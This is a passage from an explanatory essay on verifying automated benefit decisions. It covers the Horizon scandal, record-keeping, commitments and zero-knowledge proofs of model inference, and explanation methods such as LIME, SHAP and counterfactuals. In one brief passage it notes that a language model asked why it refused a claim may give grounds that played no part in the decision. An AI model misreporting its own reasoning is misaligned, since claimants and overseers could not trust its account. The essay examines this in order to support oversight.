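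The proposal has had little testing. Brandes, an independent researcher, wrote the format, the invented records and the defects himself. A language model graded the real statements, 23 of which came from one day, and he checked its grades. Nobody has tested whether readers handle a decision better with such a record than with an ordinary one.

### The Post Office and the computer that courts presumed correct

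Between 1999 and 2015, British courts accepted false records from an accounting system called Horizon. They reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local post office branches, on evidence from the system (Mayer Brown, 2025). Horizon showed shortfalls in branch accounts, and prosecutors treated them as theft, fraud or false accounting.

A subpostmaster using the Post Office's Horizon accounting system could see a shortfall but usually not the software fault behind it. In December 2019 the High Court judge Mr Justice Fraser concluded that errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, so the records could contain entries that nobody at the branch had made.

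Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal. Courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, which makes its records harder to challenge.

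In principle, a defendant can rebut the presumption. The EWI (2025), a body for expert witnesses, explains that once someone shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it worked. But defendants needed fault reports and transaction logs to show a possible malfunction, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held those records. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal*, an opinion piece, calls the challenge usually insurmountable and gives the trial of Seema Misra as an example. She went to prison in 2010, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

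The claimant in the benefits case could face the same difficulty if the office prosecuted her for lying about her payslips. The court would presume that the software's count of two was correct. She could challenge that count by pointing to the four electronic files if the office had kept the full decision record, but she would have little evidence against it if the office had stored only the count.

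The presumption saves courts from hearing proof that every till and telephone exchange worked. But the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby argues in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* for reversing it, which he says would let courts exclude unreliable evidence efficiently. A narrower reform could keep the presumption only for parties that hand over their logs and lists of known faults. This would leave routine evidence unaffected and make the party that holds the records do the work.

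Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute in May 2024 but left the presumption in place. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing it. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. A score of 74 is clearly generated, and a scanned payslip is clearly recorded. The payslip count is harder to classify because it looks like a recorded fact, but a program worked it out.

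Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, told the ministry that the legal presumption on computer evidence was increasingly unfit. Members of the House of Lords later debated a formal amendment. According to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, the minister Lord Stockwood replied that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". In 2026 that work still appeared to be under way.

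### Staff who expect an inspection

Officials and managers may also change records because they know someone will examine them. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

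Chappidi and colleagues add that staff may adjust the timing of entries, describe events favourably, leave things out or falsify records. They list these as possibilities, although Brandes cites the survey as if respondents had reported all of them. The survey is therefore good evidence that some staff resist record-keeping, but weak evidence of how often they alter records. It relied on self-reports from people recruited through an online platform, most of whom had five years' experience or less.

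Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive, and some said colleagues had become more careful. But 47% of all respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. If the benefits office ranked officials by how quickly they confirmed refusals, an official might open the payslips for a second just to have it logged.

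The office can reduce the temptation to alter decision records by not using them to rate individual staff, though it still has to investigate misconduct. It can also have the software store every change as a new entry beside the old one, so that an auditor would see any bulk change made before her visit and reversed afterwards. If she copies the records on an unannounced date, she does not have to trust the office's own history of changes.

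### How long to keep the record

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes that lawmakers have postponed automatic logging along with other duties for high-risk systems.

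These duties would not guarantee a record like the one above. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An office using a benefits model might argue that times, scores and error messages are enough.

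Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Suppose the payslip fault lasted three weeks and the office discovered it eight months later. If the office had deleted its logs after six months, it could not use them to find which of the 60 or so refusals in those weeks were wrong. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator might be able to find out how the model was built but not how it processed a particular person's case.

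The General Data Protection Regulation, however, requires data minimisation, which means using only the personal data that a purpose requires, and forbids keeping identifiable data longer than necessary. One of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents thought that the regulation and others like it required "endless retention" of business records. The regulation does require records of how an organisation processes data, but not endless storage of everything about the people concerned. Leaked payslips and medical details could do serious harm, and every extra copy adds to the risk of a leak.

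Deleting data can also hide discrimination. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force whose facial recognition system deleted the images of people it did not match. The force did this for privacy, but the deletion made it harder to assess whether the system treated groups fairly. Similarly, if the benefits office kept records only of refusals, an auditor could not compare them with approvals.

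The office could keep the full record until the time for appeals has passed and any appeal has ended. It could then delete names and scanned documents, and keep versions, scores and outcomes for audits. Nobody could later discover a misread payslip from what remained. The office could partly make up for this by sending each refused claimant a copy of her record with the refusal letter, since data protection law does not limit how long she keeps her own papers.

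An organisation should not rely on the affected person's copy of the records alone, because some faults take decades to emerge. Before Horizon, some subpostmasters used a program called Capture. The Post Office prosecuted users in the 1990s, and 29 such cases are now known, but it was 2024 before forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls. Campaigners want Parliament to overturn these convictions too, but the government has left them to the ordinary appeals process. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that the campaigner James Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that nobody could expect these people to have kept documents for over 25 years. At the time of that debate, no court had overturned a Capture conviction.

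## Proving that one rule was applied without publishing it

The benefits office writes its own decision records, so a claimant has to trust that the office did not edit her record afterwards or score her with a different model from everyone else. Cryptography can replace much of this trust. The office can use it to prove, without revealing its rule, that it fixed one rule in advance and applied it to every case. This property is called procedural regularity.

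Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) write in *Accountable Algorithms* that such a proof must show that the organisation used the same rule for every decision and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect. It must also show that anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision. If chance played a part, the proof must show that nobody with an interest in the result controlled the random numbers.

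### Why publishing the code is not enough

Kroll and colleagues object to the obvious alternative, publishing the program, because people could then game it. If a tax authority published the signs of evasion it looks for, evaders would remove those signs from their returns. This objection is weaker for a benefit, because its legal conditions are already public, but it still applies to indirect signs. A claimant who knew that each address change added six points might stop reporting her moves. Publication can also expose trade secrets and, if the office publishes its inputs as well, private data.

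A learned model's source code reveals little, because the rule lies in the fitted parameters. Publishing a program also does not show that the office ran it. Many American jurisdictions require certified software in voting machines, but Kroll and colleagues note that polling places have often used newer, uncertified versions because officials wanted a bug fix or a new function.

### Sealing the model before the year begins

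A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. In December, the office takes a file containing next year's model, data preparation and threshold and puts it through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. The office publishes this number, called a hash, in an official gazette. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

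A plain hash does not protect a secret that is easy to guess. If the office hashed only its refusal threshold, a whole number from 0 to 100, a journalist could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The office therefore adds a long random number, the opening key, before hashing:

commitment = hash(file, key).

Suppose a refused claimant goes to court in September because she suspects the office made the model stricter in the spring. The judge orders the office to hand over the file and the key, and an expert recomputes the hash. If it matches the published one, the office had fixed that exact file by the previous December. If the office retrained the model in June, it should have published a second commitment before using the new version.

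The office might claim to have lost the file or the key. The claimant can then show that the office failed to open its commitment, but not what the commitment contained. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the missing material would have hurt the office's case, as American courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

### Fixing the records

A commitment to the model does not protect the records of individual decisions. The office can link these in a hash chain, in which each entry depends on the one before:

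*h*ₙ = hash(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *r*ₙ is the hash of record *n*. If someone alters record 3,000, every later entry changes, including the last one, which the office has published. But a claimant who wants to confirm that record 3,000 is in a chain of 10,000 needs the hashes of the 7,000 records after it.

A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. With four records, the office hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

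*h*₁₂ = hash(*r*₁, *r*₂)
*h*₃₄ = hash(*r*₃, *r*₄)
root = hash(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).

The office publishes only the root. The claimant with the third record computes *r*₃ herself, gets *r*₄ and *h*₁₂ from the office, and computes the root from these three values. If her result matches the published root, her record is in the tree and nobody has altered it since publication. A separate random key for each record prevents her from using *r*₄ to guess what is in the fourth record.

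Each doubling of the records adds one hash to the check. A year's 10,000 decisions fall between 2¹³ (8,192) and 2¹⁴ (16,384), so a claimant needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, to check one record. Instead of waiting until December to publish, the office could publish a root every Friday for that week's 200 decisions and include the previous week's root in it, which would combine the tree with a chain.

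Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, built a similar system for credit decisions and tested it on 10,000 invented applicants. Building the tree took about a tenth of a second. Their tree has 32 branches at each point instead of two, and they report that a check needs three hashes. But three is the number of levels, and a standard tree of that width needs up to 31 neighbouring hashes at each level, or 93 in all. The design also assumes that the institution issuing the records is honest, which a claimant may doubt.

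### Proving one refusal

The office has now committed to a model, the claimant's data and its decision. It can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the model, that applying it to this data gives this decision.

The tiny network described earlier shows roughly how this works. For four missing payslips and three address changes, it computed *u* = 3, *v* = 1 and a score of 75. The office commits to all of these values and writes the additions and multiplications as equations between them. A step such as max(0, *x*) is awkward to write as an equation, so the office instead shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs, such as (3, 3) and (−2, 0).

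Nobody has to check the equations one by one. The software turns them into polynomials and compares the two sides at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the office had falsified a value, the chance that the two sides would still match is therefore at most

*d*/*N*,

where *N* is the number of points to choose from. In some recent systems *N* is about 2¹²⁴, so the chance is negligible. Long sums need several such comparisons, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes only *n* short rounds, or 20 for a million terms. The software derives the random points from a hash of the office's earlier commitments, so the office cannot choose convenient ones. It also masks the values it reveals with random numbers, which keeps the parameters secret.

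The checker doesn't need to know what *u* and *v* mean, because the method tests only the arithmetic. It therefore works the same way for a network with 2.1 million parameters that no expert can explain.

| | Claimant | Court | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the model | The office fixed some model before she applied | Whether the model it orders the office to disclose is that one | That it can later disprove a charge of changing the model |
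| Merkle tree | Her record is in the published set, unaltered | Whether the records it receives match those the office published | That it can disprove a charge of altering a record |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The fixed model does refuse a claim with her data | The same, without ordering disclosure | That it can satisfy both and keep the model secret |

The proof also guards against someone switching models after an independent test. If the auditor computes the commitment for the model she tested, anyone can check whether later refusals came from that model.

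### When the decision depends on chance

Suppose the office uses a language model that refuses a certain claim in 80% of runs. An official who wants to help a friend could run the claim ten times and file only a run that approved it. The chance of getting at least one approval is 89%. The proof would be valid, because the approval would be a genuine output of the committed model.

Kroll and colleagues discuss the same weakness in the American Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The first results announced for the 2012 lottery were wrong because of programming errors and lax management. The lottery's software apparently took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same winners. Publishing everything would not have helped, and it would have exposed applicants who wanted to keep their applications private.

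They propose that the State Department commit in advance to its software and the list of applicants, and then compute all random choices from one recorded seed. Outside organisations could supply the seed, or applicants could each contribute a number on their forms. The benefits office could similarly combine a number chosen by the claimant, a number the office committed to beforehand and the claim's reference number, so that each claim would have only one valid run.

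### What the proofs cost

Commitments and trees take almost no computation. Zero-knowledge proofs used to be far too slow for large models, and *DiFR* (2025) still called them impractical for language models. It cited a system that took 2,646 seconds for each token (about the size of a short word) from a 7-billion-parameter model.

Proofs for small models were already practical. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that an early system took 88.3 seconds to prove one result from an image classifier with 15 million parameters, and a later one took 2.2 seconds. The benefits network is smaller than that classifier. At 2.2 seconds a claim, the office could prove a week's 200 decisions in about seven minutes.

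The table gives published figures for larger models. The GPT-2 figures come from *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues. Those for the 13-billion-parameter model come from the system zkLLM, and those for the 32-billion-parameter model come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The figures for the largest model come from FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. The figures show what is possible, but they don't rank the systems because the teams used different hardware, text lengths and security levels.

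| System | Parameters | Reported proving time | Keeps the weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | 124 million | 21.8 seconds per inference | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | Just under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second | Yes |

If each claim file had 4,096 tokens, Sable could prove the office's 200 weekly decisions in about five hours on one graphics processor. Solberg estimates that each proof would cost 6.4 cents, which comes to $640 a year. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and he calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. The office would reach that number in two years. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

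FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof is about 19 megabytes and takes an ordinary processor about 17 seconds to check. Producing it takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for many claim files. By default it checks only one token of the reply, but that would be enough for a model that answered only "refuse" or "pay".

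Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers instead of the usual rounded decimals, which can change the output. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version fully matched the top choices of the version that FlashProve proves. Solberg found that his version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. An office that wants proofs therefore has to decide claims with the whole-number version, and its auditors have to test that version too.

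*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the substitute model by proving random samples of the ordinary calculation. With its default settings, however, just under half of the calculation could be wrong and the proof would still pass. Sampling might catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model for whole replies, but it offers one claimant little protection, since a small change in the calculation could move her score from 69 to 70.

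### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the program and model loaded there and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. The claimant's lawyer can check the signature and compare the hash with the one the office published in December.

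Hardware attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, and it can cover the software that reads payslips as well as the model. But Song notes that it requires trusting the manufacturer's keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to attackers who infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Anyone who stole a signing key could forge attestations. A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the chip maker, although the software that checks it could contain errors. Anthropic, for example, does not guarantee that FlashProve's running code matches the protocol its researchers proved secure.

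The benefits office may only need to let a court-appointed expert examine the model in confidence, compare it with the December commitment and rerun a sample of claims. This costs little and reveals the model to only one outsider. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra expense when the provider will not show the model to anyone, or when every claimant should be able to check her own decision without waiting for an expert.

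### Correct proofs of wrong decisions

The claimant whose four electronic payslips the software missed would receive a valid proof, because the committed model does give 74 points to someone with four missing payslips. The proof would still be valid if the office extended it to the software that reads documents, because that software miscounted everyone's electronic payslips in the same way. She can discover the error only if the office shows her the inputs it used.

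Procedural regularity also does not guarantee that a rule is lawful or fair, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. The office could commit in December to a model that refuses every claimant with a disability, then prove all year that it had applied the model consistently. Even a general rule can target one person if it combines enough details, such as a postcode, a gender and a birth month. Committing early makes such targeting harder, but the office may already know who will apply again.

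The office can prove some facts about the rule's content. For example, it could score each claim a second time with the claimant's gender changed, much as in Barach's audits, and include that score in the proof. If the two scores always match, the model does not use the recorded gender directly, though it may still use stand-ins for gender.

### Missing and invented cases

Like other tamper-evident storage, a Merkle tree can show that its records are unaltered but not that they are complete. Suppose the office leaves ten embarrassing refusals out of the year's tree. The other 9,990 claimants can still confirm that their records are present and unaltered, and an auditor who has only the tree cannot detect the omission.

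The ten people could notice only if they checked. If one claimant in 20 checks, the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 40%. The office can make omissions easier to find by sending every claimant a signed, numbered receipt when the claim arrives, before anyone knows the result. A missing number would then reveal an omission, and the claimant could prove that she had applied. The receipts should come from a body the office does not control, since the office could otherwise fail to issue one or give two people the same number.

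The opposite fault is adding cases that never existed. Kroll and colleagues warn that the operator of a visa lottery could enter invented applicants and give a winning place to anyone it liked. The benefits office could invent approvals to improve its statistics. If it had refused 1,000 of 10,000 real claims, adding 2,500 invented approvals would reduce its published refusal rate from 10% to 8%. An auditor could detect the invented approvals by comparing the records with the bank's list of payments.

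## Extracting reasons from a model that supplies none

The office can now prove that its model gives a claim 74 points, but the claimant still doesn't know why. The office can look for reasons with a post-hoc method, which computes a short account of the decision afterwards. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, contrast this with the ante hoc approach, in which developers build a model that people can read from the start, such as the additive formula given earlier. They argue that policy makers need to decide which approach each use requires, especially where the stakes are high. All three work for a machine-learning start-up, and their paper presents a new technique for building explainable models, so they could gain from a stricter rule. But an office that keeps its opaque model can use only post-hoc methods.

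Suppose that a claimant has irregular income and a recent address change. The network gives her 80 points, and the office refuses her claim. With the rest of her file held fixed, the network would give these scores:

| | No recent address change | Recent address change |
|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 30 | 40 |
| Irregular income | 50 | 80 |

Several methods can turn these four numbers into reasons, and each answers a different question.

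| Method | Question it answers | What the office must supply |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which features move the score most for claims like this one? | Many runs of the model, and a rule for which claims count as similar |
| SHAP | How much did each feature add, compared with a reference claim? | Many runs, and a set of reference claims |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would have led to payment? | Runs of the model, and a measure of how big a change is |
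| Recourse | What could this person do to be paid? | The same, and a list of what people can change |
| Feature tracing | Which quantities inside the model led to the output? | The fitted parameters |

The first four can work from inputs and scores alone. The office could use them even if the provider kept the model secret, as long as the contract let the office run unlimited test claims.

### LIME

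LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it to approximate a complicated model near a single case. It works in five steps:

1. Describe the claim in terms a person understands, such as "irregular income", each of which can be present or absent.
2. Make altered copies of the claim with some of these features removed.
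3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Fit an additive formula with only a few terms to the weighted scores.

In the benefits case there are only four possible copies. If the original has a weight of 1, a copy with one feature removed ½ and the copy with both removed ¼, the best-fitting formula is approximately

score = 21 + 33 × (irregular income) + 23 × (address change),

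where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. LIME would report that irregular income mattered most. The formula gives the claimant about 78 points instead of 80, and it is nearly 9 points too low for a claim with neither feature.

The analyst chooses the weights. If all four copies counted equally, the formula would give the two features 30 and 20 points. If the copy with both features removed counted for almost nothing, they would get nearly 40 and 30. Irregular income ranks first in both cases, but with more features and closer values, changing the weights could also change the order, even though the model and the claim stayed the same.

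A claim with 100 features has far too many possible copies to test them all, so LIME tests a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, which took a laptop less than three seconds. They consider the method fairly robust to random variation in the sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The office could run LIME ten times on each refusal and report only the features that ranked near the top every time.

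Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if a model's scores are highly nonlinear even among very similar claims, there may be no simple formula that describes them. The office can at least detect this by checking how well the formula fits the sampled copies.

LIME has worked well as a tool for developers. In one test, a model sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right 94% of the time on messages held back from training. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from message headers and has nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word belonged to the atheism group. A developer who saw the word list could fix this fault, which the accuracy figure did not reveal.

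### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. In their method, SHAP, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. The number of points for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ].

Here *M* is the number of features, and *f*(*S*) is the model's score given only the features in the set *S*. The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. If the features are added one at a time, in every possible order, the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the change in the score when *i* is added to them.

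Two features have two possible orders, so each change counts half:

irregular income = ½ (50 − 30) + ½ (80 − 40) = 30
address change = ½ (40 − 30) + ½ (80 − 50) = 20

SHAP attributes 30 points to the claimant's irregular income and 20 to her address change, which add up to 80 with the starting score of 30. On its own, irregular income would add 20 points and the address change 10. The other 20 are added only when a claim has both, and SHAP splits them equally between the two. The claimant would not learn from the two totals that the combination had counted against her.

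Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only division in which the points add up to the score, a missing feature gets no points, and a feature never loses points when a change to the model makes it matter more. They also show that LIME would return the same values if it used one particular set of weights, which forces its formula to match the scores with all of the features and with none of them. LIME's usual weights do not force this match, which is why the formula above gave 78.

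The division is unique only after someone has decided how to score a claim when a feature is left out. Most models cannot process a claim with a blank in it, so the software fills the gap with values from other claims and averages the resulting scores. If those claims come from freelancers, who all have irregular income, the starting score is 50. Irregular income then gets no points, and the address change gets all 30. Both divisions correctly describe the same refusal, but an office that wanted to play down a feature could choose comparison claims that gave it fewer points. Decision records should therefore include the claims used for comparison.

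Filling gaps can also produce people who could not exist, such as a claimant with no job and six payslips from an employer, and the average includes the model's scores for them. A set of 100 features has 2^100 possible subsets, so the software, like LIME, has to work from a sample and can only estimate the sum.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people how the facts would have had to differ for them to get what they wanted. For example, a bank might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have lent to her if she earned £45,000. The office can find such a statement by solving

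minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) < 70,

where *x* is the claim, *x*′ an altered claim, *f* the score and *d* the size of the change. If removing one feature counts as a change of 1, the search has three options:

| Change | Size | New score |
|---|---|---|
| No recent address change | 1 | 50 |
| Regular income | 1 | 40 |
| Both | 2 | 30 |

All three lead to payment, and the first two are equally small. SHAP gave irregular income 50% more points than the address change, but removing either one is enough. A claimant who saw only the SHAP values might spend months looking for steadier work, even though her claim would have succeeded if she had not moved. She also could not work out the effect of a change by subtracting its SHAP value. Subtracting the address change's 20 points from her score of 80 leaves 60, but the model would give her 50 if she had not moved.

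A ranking also leaves out how far the score is from the threshold. A factor worth twenty points makes no difference to a claim that scores 95, while a factor worth two points decides a claim that scores 71. An earlier version of Barach's audit flagged decisions in which protected characteristics had a large share of the attributed points. It scored 0.265 at finding the decisions that those characteristics had changed, which is worse than guessing, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

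Wachter and colleagues wrote the search in a slightly different form:

minimise λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *y*′ is a target score. The software keeps raising λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the result is close enough. This suits inputs that vary smoothly, such as income, but it would fail on the benefits case. With a target of 69, the original score of 80 misses by 11 points and the nearest alternative, 50, misses by 19, so the search would return the refused claim unchanged. For yes-or-no features, the office needs the version with the threshold.

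How the size of a change is measured matters as much as it does in LIME. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. If claimants' monthly incomes typically differ from the median by $300 and their payslip counts by one, earning $600 more is as big a change as sending two more payslips. Adding the changes also tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs.

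The researchers tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. With a cruder measure of distance, the search proposed impossible values, such as a race of 0.3 when the data allowed only 0 and 1. After they corrected this, the search reported that each of the two black students among five examples would have received an average prediction if they had scored higher on the test and been white. That is strong evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not mention race, although the same network had scored them. A counterfactual can therefore reveal that a model uses a protected characteristic, but one that omits the characteristic does not show that the model ignores it.

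Counterfactuals also help people spot wrong data. In the earlier example, the software counted only two of the six payslips a claimant sent. If the office wrote that it would have paid her had she sent six, she would know at once that it had made a mistake. A letter that only gave "missing payslips" as the main reason might leave her wondering which other documents the office wanted.

### Recourse

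The claimant who moved cannot now un-move, and her employer may decide how many shifts she gets. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that she can act on. Their search is

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*),

where *a* is an action and *A*(*x*) contains only the actions open to this person. She cannot choose her age. She can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and she can hold three credit cards but not half a card. If the benefits model treats an address change as recent for six months and she moved a month ago, her cheapest action may be to wait five months. For someone who cannot pay the rent, that is hardly recourse, so the cost function should include the time an action takes.

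For additive models, standard optimisation software can prove that no permitted action would reverse a refusal. The office can then find out before launch how many people its model would refuse whatever they did. Ustun and colleagues tested versions of a credit model that differed mainly in how strongly the training procedure favoured using fewer inputs. Accuracy barely changed, but everybody had recourse under some versions and not under others. The obstacle was an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. The researchers point out that a lender could replace it with an input that records only recent defaults, so that old ones stop counting.

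In another test, they trained a credit model without data on people under 35. To be approved, the typical young applicant it turned down had to move at least one input by 66 percentiles, for example from the 20th to the 86th. With a model trained on everyone, the figure was 14. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this difference.

American lenders commonly use SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons they list in refusal letters. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) checked how often these lists would help people who wanted to change the result. In a test using an additive model and home-equity loan data, 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no feature that would reverse the refusal if the applicant changed it alone.

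Some of this failure comes from the model. No action would have helped 22.2% of the people refused, and another 36.8% had to change at least two features together. Changing one feature would have been enough for only 41%. SHAP's lists included such a change for 22.7% of all those refused, so they missed it for about 45% of the people who could have used it. LIME's lists missed it for about 82% of them. Neither method was designed to find such changes, and the lists may still have described correctly what drove the score, but it is a mistake to send them to people as advice.

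Cheon and colleagues suggest listing features by their responsiveness, the share of possible changes to a feature that would reverse the decision. If a person with three loans would be approved with two or none, but not with one, the number of loans has a responsiveness of two-thirds. With a more complex model, even this method can produce advice that describes the model accurately but is so strange that it is a good reason not to use the model. For one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that could get him a loan was a drop of at least 581. Another could get a loan by reducing her use of her available credit from 99% to 66%, but not by reducing it to 55%.

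Advice also becomes less reliable as models become more complex. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods and found none that was best at everything. The method of Wachter and colleagues worked for every refused person when the model was additive. On a small neural network, it worked for 74% of those refused in data on criminal defendants and 70% in data on credit.

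They also tested whether advice survived a switch to a model trained on different data. For six of seven methods designed for such changes, between 34% and 76% of the neural-network advice still worked. The seventh, LARR, scored 100%, but it had failed in every case on the neural network for criminal defendants. Each test used at most 50 people, so small differences between methods mean little. A claimant who follows the office's advice in May could still be refused by the version it installs in June. The office could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if it changes the model.

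A person who is entitled to a benefit should not have to change her circumstances to get it. If the model refused her because of irregular income, which the benefit rules allow, the office should correct the decision instead of telling her what to change to get a different result.

### Getting reasons from a language model

All of these methods can be applied to text. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on written messages by deleting words, and an office whose language model decides claims could delete sentences from the file and record how the probability of "refuse" changes. With 5,000 runs per refusal and 20 refusals a week, this would take 100,000 runs of a large model each week. A counterfactual test takes much less computation. An official could change only the postcode and run the file again, but she would first have to suspect that the postcode affected the decision.

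She could also ask the model why it refused the claim. This needs no special access, but a model that has already decided may give grounds that played no part in the decision. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Anthropic's models could report on what was happening inside them. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept while a model was running and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that the model has some access to its own workings, but not enough for a refusal letter to rely on its explanation.

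Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning included "only two payslips received", an official could spot the error without any knowledge of neural networks. The office needs the full text for this, but some providers release only a summary, and even the full text may be incomplete.

Feature tracing examines the computation inside the model. The quantities inside a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express them as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label each feature by reading the passages that activate it, and calculate how strongly the active features raise or lower one another's activation and the probability of the next word.

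Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how one of Anthropic's models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence of how the model reached its answer than the model's own account, because the researchers changed a step in the computation and the answer changed as they had predicted.

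However, they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that people needed a few hours to understand the result, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, the office's 20 weekly refusals would take 60 hours and yield about five usable accounts, assuming that a claim file of several thousand words is no harder to analyse than a single sentence. Software can do some of the labelling, but explaining a decision by a model that first writes 500 words of reasoning would also require a separate trace for each word that mattered.

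Even a quick and complete trace would not explain the decision in terms a claimant could use. Suppose it showed that a feature active in passages about casual work had raised the probability of "refuse". The provider could use this to test whether the model was more likely to refuse people because they did casual work, and retrain it if so. But the label "casual work" is a researcher's interpretation of examples, and the feature may also respond to other things. Under the benefit rule, the question is whether the claimant has proved her income, which an official can answer only from her payslips.

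## Checking whether the extracted reasons are true

An explanation of a model's output implies a prediction that the output would have been different if the thing it names had been different. To test the prediction, someone changes that input, runs the model again and compares the results. For example, the network refused the claimant with irregular income and a recent address change, giving her 80 points. According to a counterfactual explanation, the office would have paid her if she had not moved. An official removes the address change from a copy of her claim and reruns it. The score falls to 50, which is low enough for payment, so the explanation was true. LIME's formula predicts 54 for that copy. For a copy with regular income, it predicts 44 and the network gives 40. Both predictions are four points too high but lead to the right decision.

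SHAP's points are harder to test because they don't predict the result of a single change, as with this claimant's address change. The office therefore has to write down what each reason should predict before testing.

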